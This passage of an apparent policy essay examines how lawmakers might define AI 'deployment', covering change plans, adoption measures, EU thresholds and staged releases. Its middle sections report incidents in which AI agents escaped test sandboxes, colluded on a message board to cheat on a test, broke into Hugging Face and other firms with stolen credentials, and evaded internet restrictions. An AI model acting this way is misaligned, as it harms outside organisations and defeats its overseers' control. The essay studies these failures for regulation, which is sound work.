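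Medical devices offer some evidence that a strict rule on reassessment can leave people with a worse product than a lenient one would. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead European manufacturers to sell devices whose AI never changes. Such devices gradually become less accurate as patients and medical practice change. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, predicts that useful improvements in surgical software will be delayed if manufacturers have no well-designed change plans.

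Change plans are the best reply to this objection, because only changes outside the plan need a new approval, but few manufacturers have used them so far. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek of the Washington University School of Medicine and colleagues found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. The researchers did not identify why. One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and makers of innovative devices often cannot foresee them.

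This is harder for general-purpose models, because people use them for thousands of tasks and no set of tests covers every task. A device for detecting lung disease, by contrast, has a defined use, so its manufacturer can specify how many cases it must find.

A plan for a narrower product built on such a model is easier to imagine. Cursor's could allow retraining on user feedback several times a day, provided that each version scored within two percentage points of the last fully assessed version on tests of coding and security. The rate at which Composer made edits would also have to stay within 10% of that version's rate. New tools, a new base model or the removal of a safeguard would require a fresh assessment. For an urgent security fix, Cursor could release the update immediately and report it within three days. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

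The limit on the edit rate would have caught Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits. But that limit is easy to think of now that Cursor has described the problem, and an earlier plan might well have measured only whether the code worked. The plan would therefore need to require Cursor to monitor for unexpected changes and add new limits in response.

The official could then leave routine retraining out of the register. The register would list each fully assessed version and each change outside its plan. Cursor would keep a log of the other versions for inspectors.

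## Deployment measured by reach and reliance

In this section, "deployment" means how much people use a system, trust it and give it power to act. Reach is how many people, organisations or decisions the system affects, and reliance is how much they depend on it. Both can rise or fall, so the official who keeps the register would measure them at intervals instead of recording deployment dates.

The argument for measuring deployment by reach and reliance is that access only gives people the opportunity to use a system. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 three days after its launch, hundreds of millions of people could open it, but few of them can have built much around it. A scheduling program that a few hundred hospitals have used for years has far fewer users, but switching it off would probably do more damage.

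### From invention to diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, even if the technology improves fast. They divide the path from a new method to its social effects into stages, and Narayanan gives examples in his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*. Invention produces methods and capabilities, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as an AI code editor. Diffusion is the spread of those products through society. It begins with early adoption, such as individuals using AI to make simple apps, and continues with adaptation, when people and institutions change how they work.

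Each stage has a different maximum speed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written after GPT-5's release in August 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that individuals need time to learn a new tool, but their habits change predictably. Changes to organisations and laws often require many parties to act together, and may not happen for decades. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although failing to modernise it has been enormously costly.

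They write that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that a company can put a new capability into a product with hundreds of millions of users overnight without many of them using it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. (Narayanan and Kapoor also write that benefits and risks arise when AI is "deployed", which only makes sense if the word includes use. What they usually call diffusion is close to what "deployment" means in this section.)

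### The argument for faster uptake

Scott Alexander, a doctor who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, expects much faster uptake than Narayanan and Kapoor do. His reply to them, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that they look at the most cautious adopters when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital that buys a sepsis-prediction tool holds meetings, signs a contract and trains its staff, while a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without anyone's permission.

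The two sides disagree about what doctors already do. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI of some kind, but often for jobs such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The figures probably differ so much because different doctors answered different questions. Neither figure shows how often the chatbot changed a patient's treatment, which would be the most useful measure of reliance.

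They also disagree about whether time spent is a good measure. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Alexander answers that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that a government could get its tariff rates from a single chatbot session. He expects most of the important effects to come from use by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces.

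Alexander is right that an average over all users can hide the users who matter most, and the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic fits his claim about laboratories. But his argument does not justify relying on the headline numbers about rapid adoption, because a count of everyone who has tried a chatbot shows no more about laboratories and armies than an average does.

### What could be measured

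| Measure | What to count | What the count leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | People who use the system in a week or month | Whether they want a recipe or a diagnosis |
| Share of firms | Firms that report any use | How many employees use it, and for what |
| Decisions delegated | Decisions that take effect before a person checks them | How much depends on each decision |
| Permissions granted | Files, accounts and tools the system can use without asking | Whether it ever uses them |
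| Unsupervised work | How long the system runs before it stops or someone interrupts | How difficult or risky the work is |
| Cost of switching off | Losses and delays if the system stopped tomorrow | Dependence that nobody notices until it does stop |

Counts of users and firms measure reach, and the other four measure reliance. Reach is much better documented, mainly because a survey can measure it with one question.

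### How many American firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. Those figures covered AI used to produce goods or services. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI used in any business function, and the figure rose to about 18%. The new wording apparently raised the figure by more than the previous two years of growth had.

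Under the broader question, the share of firms answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The wording changed again when an executive order led the Census Bureau to ask firms about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In the next survey, 24.2% answered yes, and the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* cautions that nobody has established that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers.

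The headline figure counts every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI at the turn of the year accounted for 32% of employment. Of those firms, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks. So at most about a third of the firms using AI, or roughly 6% of all firms, were handing whole tasks over to it.

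Firms can also be wrong about whether their employees use AI, since some workers use it at firms that have not adopted it. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census figure of 18% with a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025.

Other surveys of firms have found much higher rates of AI use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. A Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through its training programme found that 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully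 integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

All these surveys cover AI as a whole. The official could not use them to record the reach of Fable 5, because few include a question about which model a firm uses, and many firms would not know. The developer and the companies that resell its model have those numbers and publish them when they choose to.

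### How much freedom users give coding agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a file editor or a browser. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asks users to approve its actions, but they can let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used records of real sessions to study how much freedom users allowed.

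Its best-known finding is about the longest turns, a turn being the agent's work from a user's instruction until it stops. Over three months these grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, then shortened somewhat after mid-January 2026. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons for the decline, neither of which has much to do with trust in the agent: the number of users had doubled, and people had gone back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

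These are extreme cases, about one turn in a thousand. The median turn lasts around 45 seconds. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, quotes the study as finding that nearly every percentile below the 99th had stayed about the same. Someone who read only the headline could easily think that programmers generally left the agent alone for most of an hour.

In more ordinary use, new users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to have switched from approving each step in advance to watching for problems, so a register that counted only automatic approvals would overstate how much oversight they had given up.

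*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* argues that users allow existing models less autonomy than the models could handle, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the number of times staff stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The study also contrasts the agent's longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. This comparison is weaker than it looks because METR's figure is the time a human would need, and an agent may do the same work much faster.

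How long an agent works is also a poor measure of how much harm it can do, since it can spend forty minutes renaming variables or delete a customer database in a second. People may also give an agent more autonomy for reasons other than trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people watched an agent depended on the risk of the task, their trust in the agent, how much time they had, and how tired they were.

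Permissions might be the most useful thing to record, because they limit what an agent can do even when it malfunctions. The record would have to include permissions that users later withdraw. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 research papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents. Most of the commercial agents let users change or revoke permissions, while few of the research systems did. The commercial agents also tended to offer only one way to avoid constant requests, which was to delegate permission decisions to an AI safeguard that users could not always control.

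### The cost of switching off

If a system has become important, removing it should harm its users. In a 2026 survey of small firms by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, 78% of those using AI said that limiting access would slow their growth and 75% said it would hurt their profits, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*. These figures are a rough proxy for importance at best, because the firms were predicting their own losses and the Chamber also reports their worries about the cost of AI regulation.

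An interruption gives better evidence of reliance than a prediction does. Researchers could have used the nineteen days without Fable 5 to compare missed deadlines or unfinished work at firms that had used it and at similar firms that had not. They might have found very little difference, because Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available. A firm can depend heavily on AI without depending much on any one model. For a register of individual models, the disruption from switching one off therefore depends as much on the alternatives as on the model itself.

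### One adoption curve, several dates

Anyone who wants a single date from a gradual measure has to choose a threshold, and the choice can move the date by years. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The simplest version is the logistic curve, in which the share of adopters at time t is

A(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

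where r is the growth rate and m is the time at which half have adopted. The ratio of users to non-users, A/(1 − A), then grows exponentially at rate r. The time needed to get from a share a to a share b is the natural logarithm of the ratio at b divided by the ratio at a, all divided by r.

If r = 1 per year, adoption takes ln 11 ≈ 2.4 years to grow from 1% to 10%, because the ratio of users to non-users grows elevenfold, from 1:99 to 1:9. Growing from 10% to 50%, where the ratio is 1:1, takes another ln 9 ≈ 2.2 years. So if 1% of firms use a system on 1 January 2027, 10% will use it in late May 2029 and 50% in early August 2031. An official who treats 10% as the point of influence would record a date more than two years earlier than one who waits for 50%, even though they agree on the facts.

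Early measurements can mislead because, on this curve, adoption grows by about one percentage point a year when it is at 1%, but by 25 points a year when it is at 50%.

The Census figures fit a slower curve. The rise from 17.3% to 24.6% in just under eleven months implies a growth rate of about 0.5 per year, and the rise from 3.7% to about 10% in roughly two years on the earlier question implies much the same rate. If that rate continued and every firm eventually adopted AI, half of American firms would be using it around the end of 2028. If adoption levels off at 60% of firms, the same two data points imply that half of all firms would be using AI about a year later. There isn't yet enough data to tell which ceiling is right.

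### Laws that already count users

Under EU law, an AI model's reach can add to its provider's duties. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used less computation than the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Most of the criteria, listed in the Act's Annex XIII, concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and capabilities, but two concern reach. One is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. The other is the number of registered end-users.

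The Commission still has to decide whether a model that passes 10,000 business users is a systemic risk. The test counts registrations, so a firm that opened an account and tried the model once counts as much as one that runs its invoicing on it. The criterion is therefore closer to a measure of access than of use.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, has a firmer threshold. An online platform or search engine qualifies as "very large" if it averages at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Once the Commission has designated a service, the company must assess the service's systemic risks every year, reduce them and pay for independent audits. Companies have to publish their user numbers every six months, and a service can lose its status if it stays below the threshold for a year. Legislators wrote these rules with social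 networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind, but the rules show that a regulator can enforce duties based on active use.

### Reach is known late

A threshold based on user numbers can apply only after a system has users. Under the Digital Services Act, a company averages its user numbers over six months, the Commission then decides whether to designate the service, and the extra duties begin four months after that. A service could pass the threshold of 45 million users and operate for most of a year before the duties applied. That is a long delay for a product such as ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users worldwide in about two months.

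Forecasts can shorten the delay. The Census Bureau also asks firms about their plans, and the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, which matched the share using it by the end of June. Over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and the share in mid-June was 20.6%. Firms as a group predicted their own adoption well, but nobody has shown that they could predict which model they would choose. A duty on a particular developer would depend on that prediction.

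Legislators can also set the threshold low. On the curve above, lowering it from 50% to 10% makes the duties apply 2.2 years earlier. And they can impose some duties at first supply and use reach only to add more, so that a developer is never unregulated while its users accumulate.

### Who controls reach

A developer controls when it supplies a model, but not what customers trust the model to do. If an accounting firm lets an agent pay invoices without review, reliance on the model increases even though the developer has done nothing and may not know. If the model's weights are open, the developer cannot count its users. Penalising a developer for missing a threshold it could not observe would be unfair.

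But developers influence reliance more than this suggests. OpenAI raised the use of thinking models by changing a default, and Anthropic chose to make Claude Code ask for approval unless the user decides otherwise. A regulator could reasonably hold a developer responsible for its defaults and for the usage numbers it can see on its own servers. The accounting firm chose to remove the review, so it should have to justify that choice. The AI Act already divides responsibility similarly for high-risk systems by giving deployers their own duties. There is no good answer for open weights. Surveys and download counts give a rough idea of reach, but a download may lead to no use at all or to a product with millions of customers.

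### Few users with great power

Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding security flaws, but it went to only around 200 organisations, a fiftieth of Annex XIII's figure of 10,000 business users. A model that only its developer's staff use to build its successor would have even fewer users. Both would be near the bottom of any register that ranked models by audience, below a popular photo-editing app.

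Supporters of this view can reply that reach is only half of the measure. An agent with permission to change a laboratory's training code would score low on users and very high on permissions. This answers the objection in principle, but the official still has no way to combine the two numbers, because no fact determines how many chatbot users are equivalent to one agent with access to a power grid.

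Separate thresholds avoid the problem. A law could apply extra duties when a system either passes 10,000 business users or gets permission to act without review on infrastructure listed in the law. Annex XIII partly takes this approach, because its capability criteria include a model's autonomy and access to tools, but it gives no figure for either. To verify the second threshold, an inspector would have to check the permissions inside each customer's systems.

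## Whether harm waits for release

Treating first supply as deployment makes most sense if a model does little harm to outsiders before they can get it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing, and OpenAI also found unauthorised outside contact during training. Models can therefore harm outsiders before release, but whether "deployment" should cover testing and training as a result is less clear. This section sorts the cases by stage (training, testing, internal use or release) and leaves the meaning of "deployment" open until the facts are clear.

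### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents stuck on their tasks got onto the internet and looked for answers. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

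According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used someone's account at a storage company that OpenAI does not name.

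Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack.

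Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, then disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July.

Only part of this harm came from an unreleased model. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that a small number of its staff used for internal research. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been available to the public since 9 July, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Sol agents also ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data. These agents used a test version of Sol, which OpenAI stresses had fewer safeguards than the version customers use.

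Agents had begun contacting outside systems two months earlier. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used someone else's Hugging Face credentials to look for a file. On 26 May, agents in another research run also used someone else's credentials, this time to create a repository and a small application on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May events on Hugging Face were connected to the July breach. Around 26 May, some OpenAI staff saw an agent reaching the internet when it was not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

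### Anthropic's six test runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into the systems of one of three real organisations.

Each run was a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing firm that provided the environment.

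Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model then reached more of that company's infrastructure. The third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It was a research model not intended for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

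The earliest incidents date to April, but Anthropic did not date each one or say which models customers could already use at the time. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 may therefore have caused harm before or after their release. When Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, it had contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### The incidents by stage

OpenAI had another incident in September, after it had tightened its controls. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that an agent had got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that this happened on 20 September during a training run, which OpenAI stopped.

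| Date in 2026 | Model | Stage | Outsiders affected | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | OpenAI research models | Training and other research runs | Hugging Face and some of its users | A search for one file; a repository and a small application created |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI research model | Testing; a few staff also used it | Hugging Face, a Modal customer, a user of a storage company | With Sol, 41 servers and four private code repositories |
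| 8–13 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Testing; also public from 9 July | Hugging Face, a user of the storage company | A smaller part of the same breach |
| April or later | Claude Opus 4.7 | Testing | One company | Credentials and several hundred rows of data, over four runs |
| April or later | Claude Mythos 5 | Testing | A security company and others | Malicious software on 15 systems |
| April or later | Anthropic research model | Testing | One company | One application |
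| 20 September | OpenAI model | Training | The operator of a public chatbot | A query to the chatbot |

The table shows that harm can occur before release, but gives little indication of how often it does. Anthropic looked only at cybersecurity tests, in which the model has instructions to attack something. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, though the risk was no longer hypothetical.

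### Counting contact with outside systems

A definition based on first supply excludes all of these runs. Even if Irregular had its own access to Anthropic's models, SB 53's exception for evaluation would probably apply. A definition based on internal use also fits badly, because the developers were training or testing the models rather than using them for work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or "applying it to certain real-world tasks". This covers supply and internal use but leaves out a sealed test that leaks.

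The official who keeps the register might list OpenAI's research model as deployed because a few staff used it for research. But the entry would record their ordinary work and omit the test in which the model broke into another company.

The alternative is to count as deployment any run in which a model has access to systems belonging to someone outside the company. METR already uses "deployment" in a similar way. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents used inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. This kind of deployment has no launch decision, so an official could record only what the agents were doing.

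Which cases the law covers depends on what "access" means. If it counts only access that the developer meant to give, it includes the training run of 13 May, which OpenAI had allowed to use the internet. It excludes the July tests and all six Anthropic runs, because both companies thought those environments were closed, so it would miss the worst of the cases it was written to cover.

If the law treats actual contact with people as deployment, every case in the table is a deployment. But the developer learns that a run was a deployment only after it has reached someone, and Anthropic took up to three months to find out. That is too late for a duty to take precautions to begin, but not for a duty to warn the people affected.

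The law could also count a run as a deployment whenever the model might get out if the isolation failed. Precautions would then start in time, but the number of deployments would be enormous. All 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed might qualify, although only about one in 23,500 led to a break-in.

The most workable version would therefore require precautions for every run in which a sufficiently capable model uses tools, whether or not the developer intends it to reach the internet. It would require a report only if the model made unauthorised contact and either changed something or obtained data that was not public. Merely reading a public web page would not require a report.

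A reporting duty of this kind could have made a difference at OpenAI. The agents created a repository with other people's credentials on 26 May, 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The duty would have helped only if someone had detected this at the time, but OpenAI's staff had already noticed other unauthorised internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A legal duty to report would have given the people who saw them a reason to take the matter further.

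A definition of deployment based on outside contact still leaves out harm to the developer. On 19 July, for example, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. A rule for unauthorised contact could include the developer's systems, but deployment would then mean a model exceeding its permissions anywhere.

### OpenAI's rules for training

OpenAI has moved towards precautions that do not depend on release. In August 2026, it began to require monitoring of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. (Reinforcement learning is the part of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.) For models in the Astra family, the rule covers all use that involves tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an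 estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

On 28 September OpenAI went further, stating in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants the argument before training continues, when the developer may not have decided whether to deploy the model. It calls full safety cases an aspiration because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

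*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure. After the training team writes its safety case, someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time. After a serious incident, OpenAI would tell affected third parties as soon as possible and publish its findings.

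OpenAI set these guidelines for itself and can change them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They would apply to the September incident. But the July breach happened during tests of a model, so the guidelines would have prevented it only if the case for training had dealt with the same faulty environment.

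Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for, and if they draw it too tightly, their argument leaves out some of the risks. In OpenAI's tests, agents escaped their sandboxes through a service that supplied software to them. A safety case that treated the model and its sandbox as the whole system could have been sound about both and still missed that route.

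By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) had divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review required before a model moves to the next stage. It also says that frontier training should have no live internet access. OpenAI therefore still reserves "deployment" for use by its staff or by outsiders, but puts strict controls on the research stage too. This is good evidence that a company can regulate training without redefining "deployment".

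### Whether better isolation would be enough

The best case against redefining deployment is that these incidents were security failures. Anthropic considers its own closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what people want. Someone had left a connection open, and a careful check would have found it. A law could require developers to seal test environments, have outsiders inspect them and watch the logs, just as it can require a laboratory to contain a virus without calling every experiment a release.

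OpenAI found that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later test, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. OpenAI already had strong safeguards for its released systems but had not applied them to these tests.

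Training, as well as isolation, seems to affect how much damage a leak causes. Anthropic's models all had the same kind of accidental access but reacted differently. Opus 4.7 continued in all four runs after its written reasoning had identified the target as real, while the newest model stopped once it reached that conclusion. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison.

Isolation also may not hold for long. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The September incident supports this view, since an agent found a gap even after OpenAI had spent weeks hardening its systems. However, the agent only queried a chatbot. If later failures stay that small, the security measures are working reasonably well.

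So the incidents strongly support rules on training and testing, but give less support for using the word "deployment" to impose them. Duties based on deployment could miss the stages where these incidents happened. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under California and EU law, applies its process for assessing and reducing risk to models it has deployed externally. The process covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks from getting around oversight. A legislator who keeps a narrow definition therefore needs to name training and testing separately.

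### Misuse of released models

People can also use a released model to cause harm on purpose. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described how a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations around the world and got into a small number of them. Claude Code was an ordinary product at the time, and the attackers got around its usual safeguards.

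That campaign breached a similar number of organisations to the 2026 incidents, but its attackers chose their targets and wanted the information they took, while OpenAI's agents were looking for answers to a test. The Record reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Unlike accidents in testing, misuse can also grow as customers are added, because each one might attempt it. First supply therefore remains a sensible point for duties about misuse, such as checking who customers are and blocking dangerous requests.

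One campaign and a handful of test failures cannot show which stage causes more harm overall. The comparison also depends on whether one counts total incidents or incidents per run. To use invented figures, suppose people use a released agent 100 million times a month and one use in a million ends in an unauthorised intrusion. That makes 100 intrusions a month, far more than Anthropic found in its tests, although the rate per run is about 40 times lower than in those tests. A regulator deciding where to put most of its staff would look at the total, while a developer deciding how carefully to watch each test would look at the rate.

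### What a record of incidents would need

Nobody has published a record that would allow this comparison. The nearest is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR groups them by source, with 18 from its own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that stayed anonymous. It believes most of the public cases happened in real use. But 21 of the 24 public cases come from Anthropic's system cards, which probably reflects the amount Anthropic publishes more than the way its models behave. METR also leaves out harm that users intended, and it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

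The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. It includes the Anthropic case because the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems (OECD, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests*, 2026). This criterion is sensible because it does not depend on release, but a count of such entries cannot be turned into a rate without a total to divide it by.

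A record could settle whether harm occurs before release if it listed, for every incident, the stage of the run, whether the developer had already released the model, which safeguards were on, who outside the developer was affected and how badly, and whether a person intended the harm. It would also need to give, for each stage, the number of runs in which a model could use tools and the share of those runs that anyone had checked. Without that share, a company that never checked its runs would appear safer than Anthropic.

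Much of the data should exist, since OpenAI's September guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what agents do in reinforcement learning, testing and internal use. Outside researchers would still need access to these records. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run automated searches over training data, partly to find out how often similar incidents happened during training. Data on how customers use released models would have to come from separate misuse reports that protect customers' privacy.

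Such a record might cover two years at several companies. If it showed that serious break-ins during training and testing nearly stopped once developers improved isolation and monitoring, security rules would be enough and deployment could still mean supply or use. If the break-ins continued at a similar rate as models improved, it would make more sense to treat any tool-using run of a highly capable model as deployment, with a safety review before it starts. If nearly all the serious harm came from customers, first supply would deserve most of the attention it gets in current law.

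## Whether staged release limits spread and reveals faults

In this section, "deployment" again means the series of decisions that widen access to a model. Developers who release a model in stages expect it to have little effect on everyone else while few people have access, and they expect early users to run into its faults before the public does. If the early decisions bring neither benefit, a preview does little more than delay the launch, and lawmakers have less reason to treat the two differently.

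### Weights that leaked

In 2022, Stability AI planned a two-stage release of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. People could first use it on hosted servers, and the weights would follow. According to Solaiman, somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release. That was too soon for anyone to have learned much from the first stage, since substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks and sometimes years, as Solaiman also notes.

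In 2023, Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week after Meta announced the models, somebody posted a link to download the weights on the message board 4chan.

A single careless or disloyal recipient can leak a downloaded model. Solaiman therefore considers gating downloads unreliable, though still somewhat useful. But neither leak is much of a guide to the 2026 previews, because partners in those previews sent requests to a hosted model and never held the weights.

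### Mythos Preview on a private forum

Unauthorized users can get into hosted previews too. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group, which tracks unreleased models on a Discord channel, gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so the report has better support than an anonymous claim.

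The group guessed the model's web address from how Anthropic names its other models' addresses. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some of that knowledge came from data hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. It also helped that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The trade site VKTR reports that the group tried several strategies before one succeeded.

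Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence of any effect beyond that environment. When Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, the group still had access two weeks after getting in. Anthropic may well have learned of the problem from the reporters.

The harm seems to have been small, since the group reportedly acted out of curiosity and did not use the model for attacks. Nobody has reported that it obtained the weights, so Anthropic could end the access once it found the route. Stability AI and Meta could not do this. A quieter group with worse intentions might have kept its access for longer.

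David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also said that China must already have the model, but offered no evidence. Simple arithmetic supports his claim about the leak. If each person with access had a one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 100 people and about 95% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) with 3,000. The rate is invented, but at any fixed rate the risk rises quickly as more people join a preview.

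Even a preview that never leaks can affect many people. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, so one organisation's access changed software used all over the world. The effect in this case was good, but if a partner accepted a bad repair from the model, it would reach the same people.

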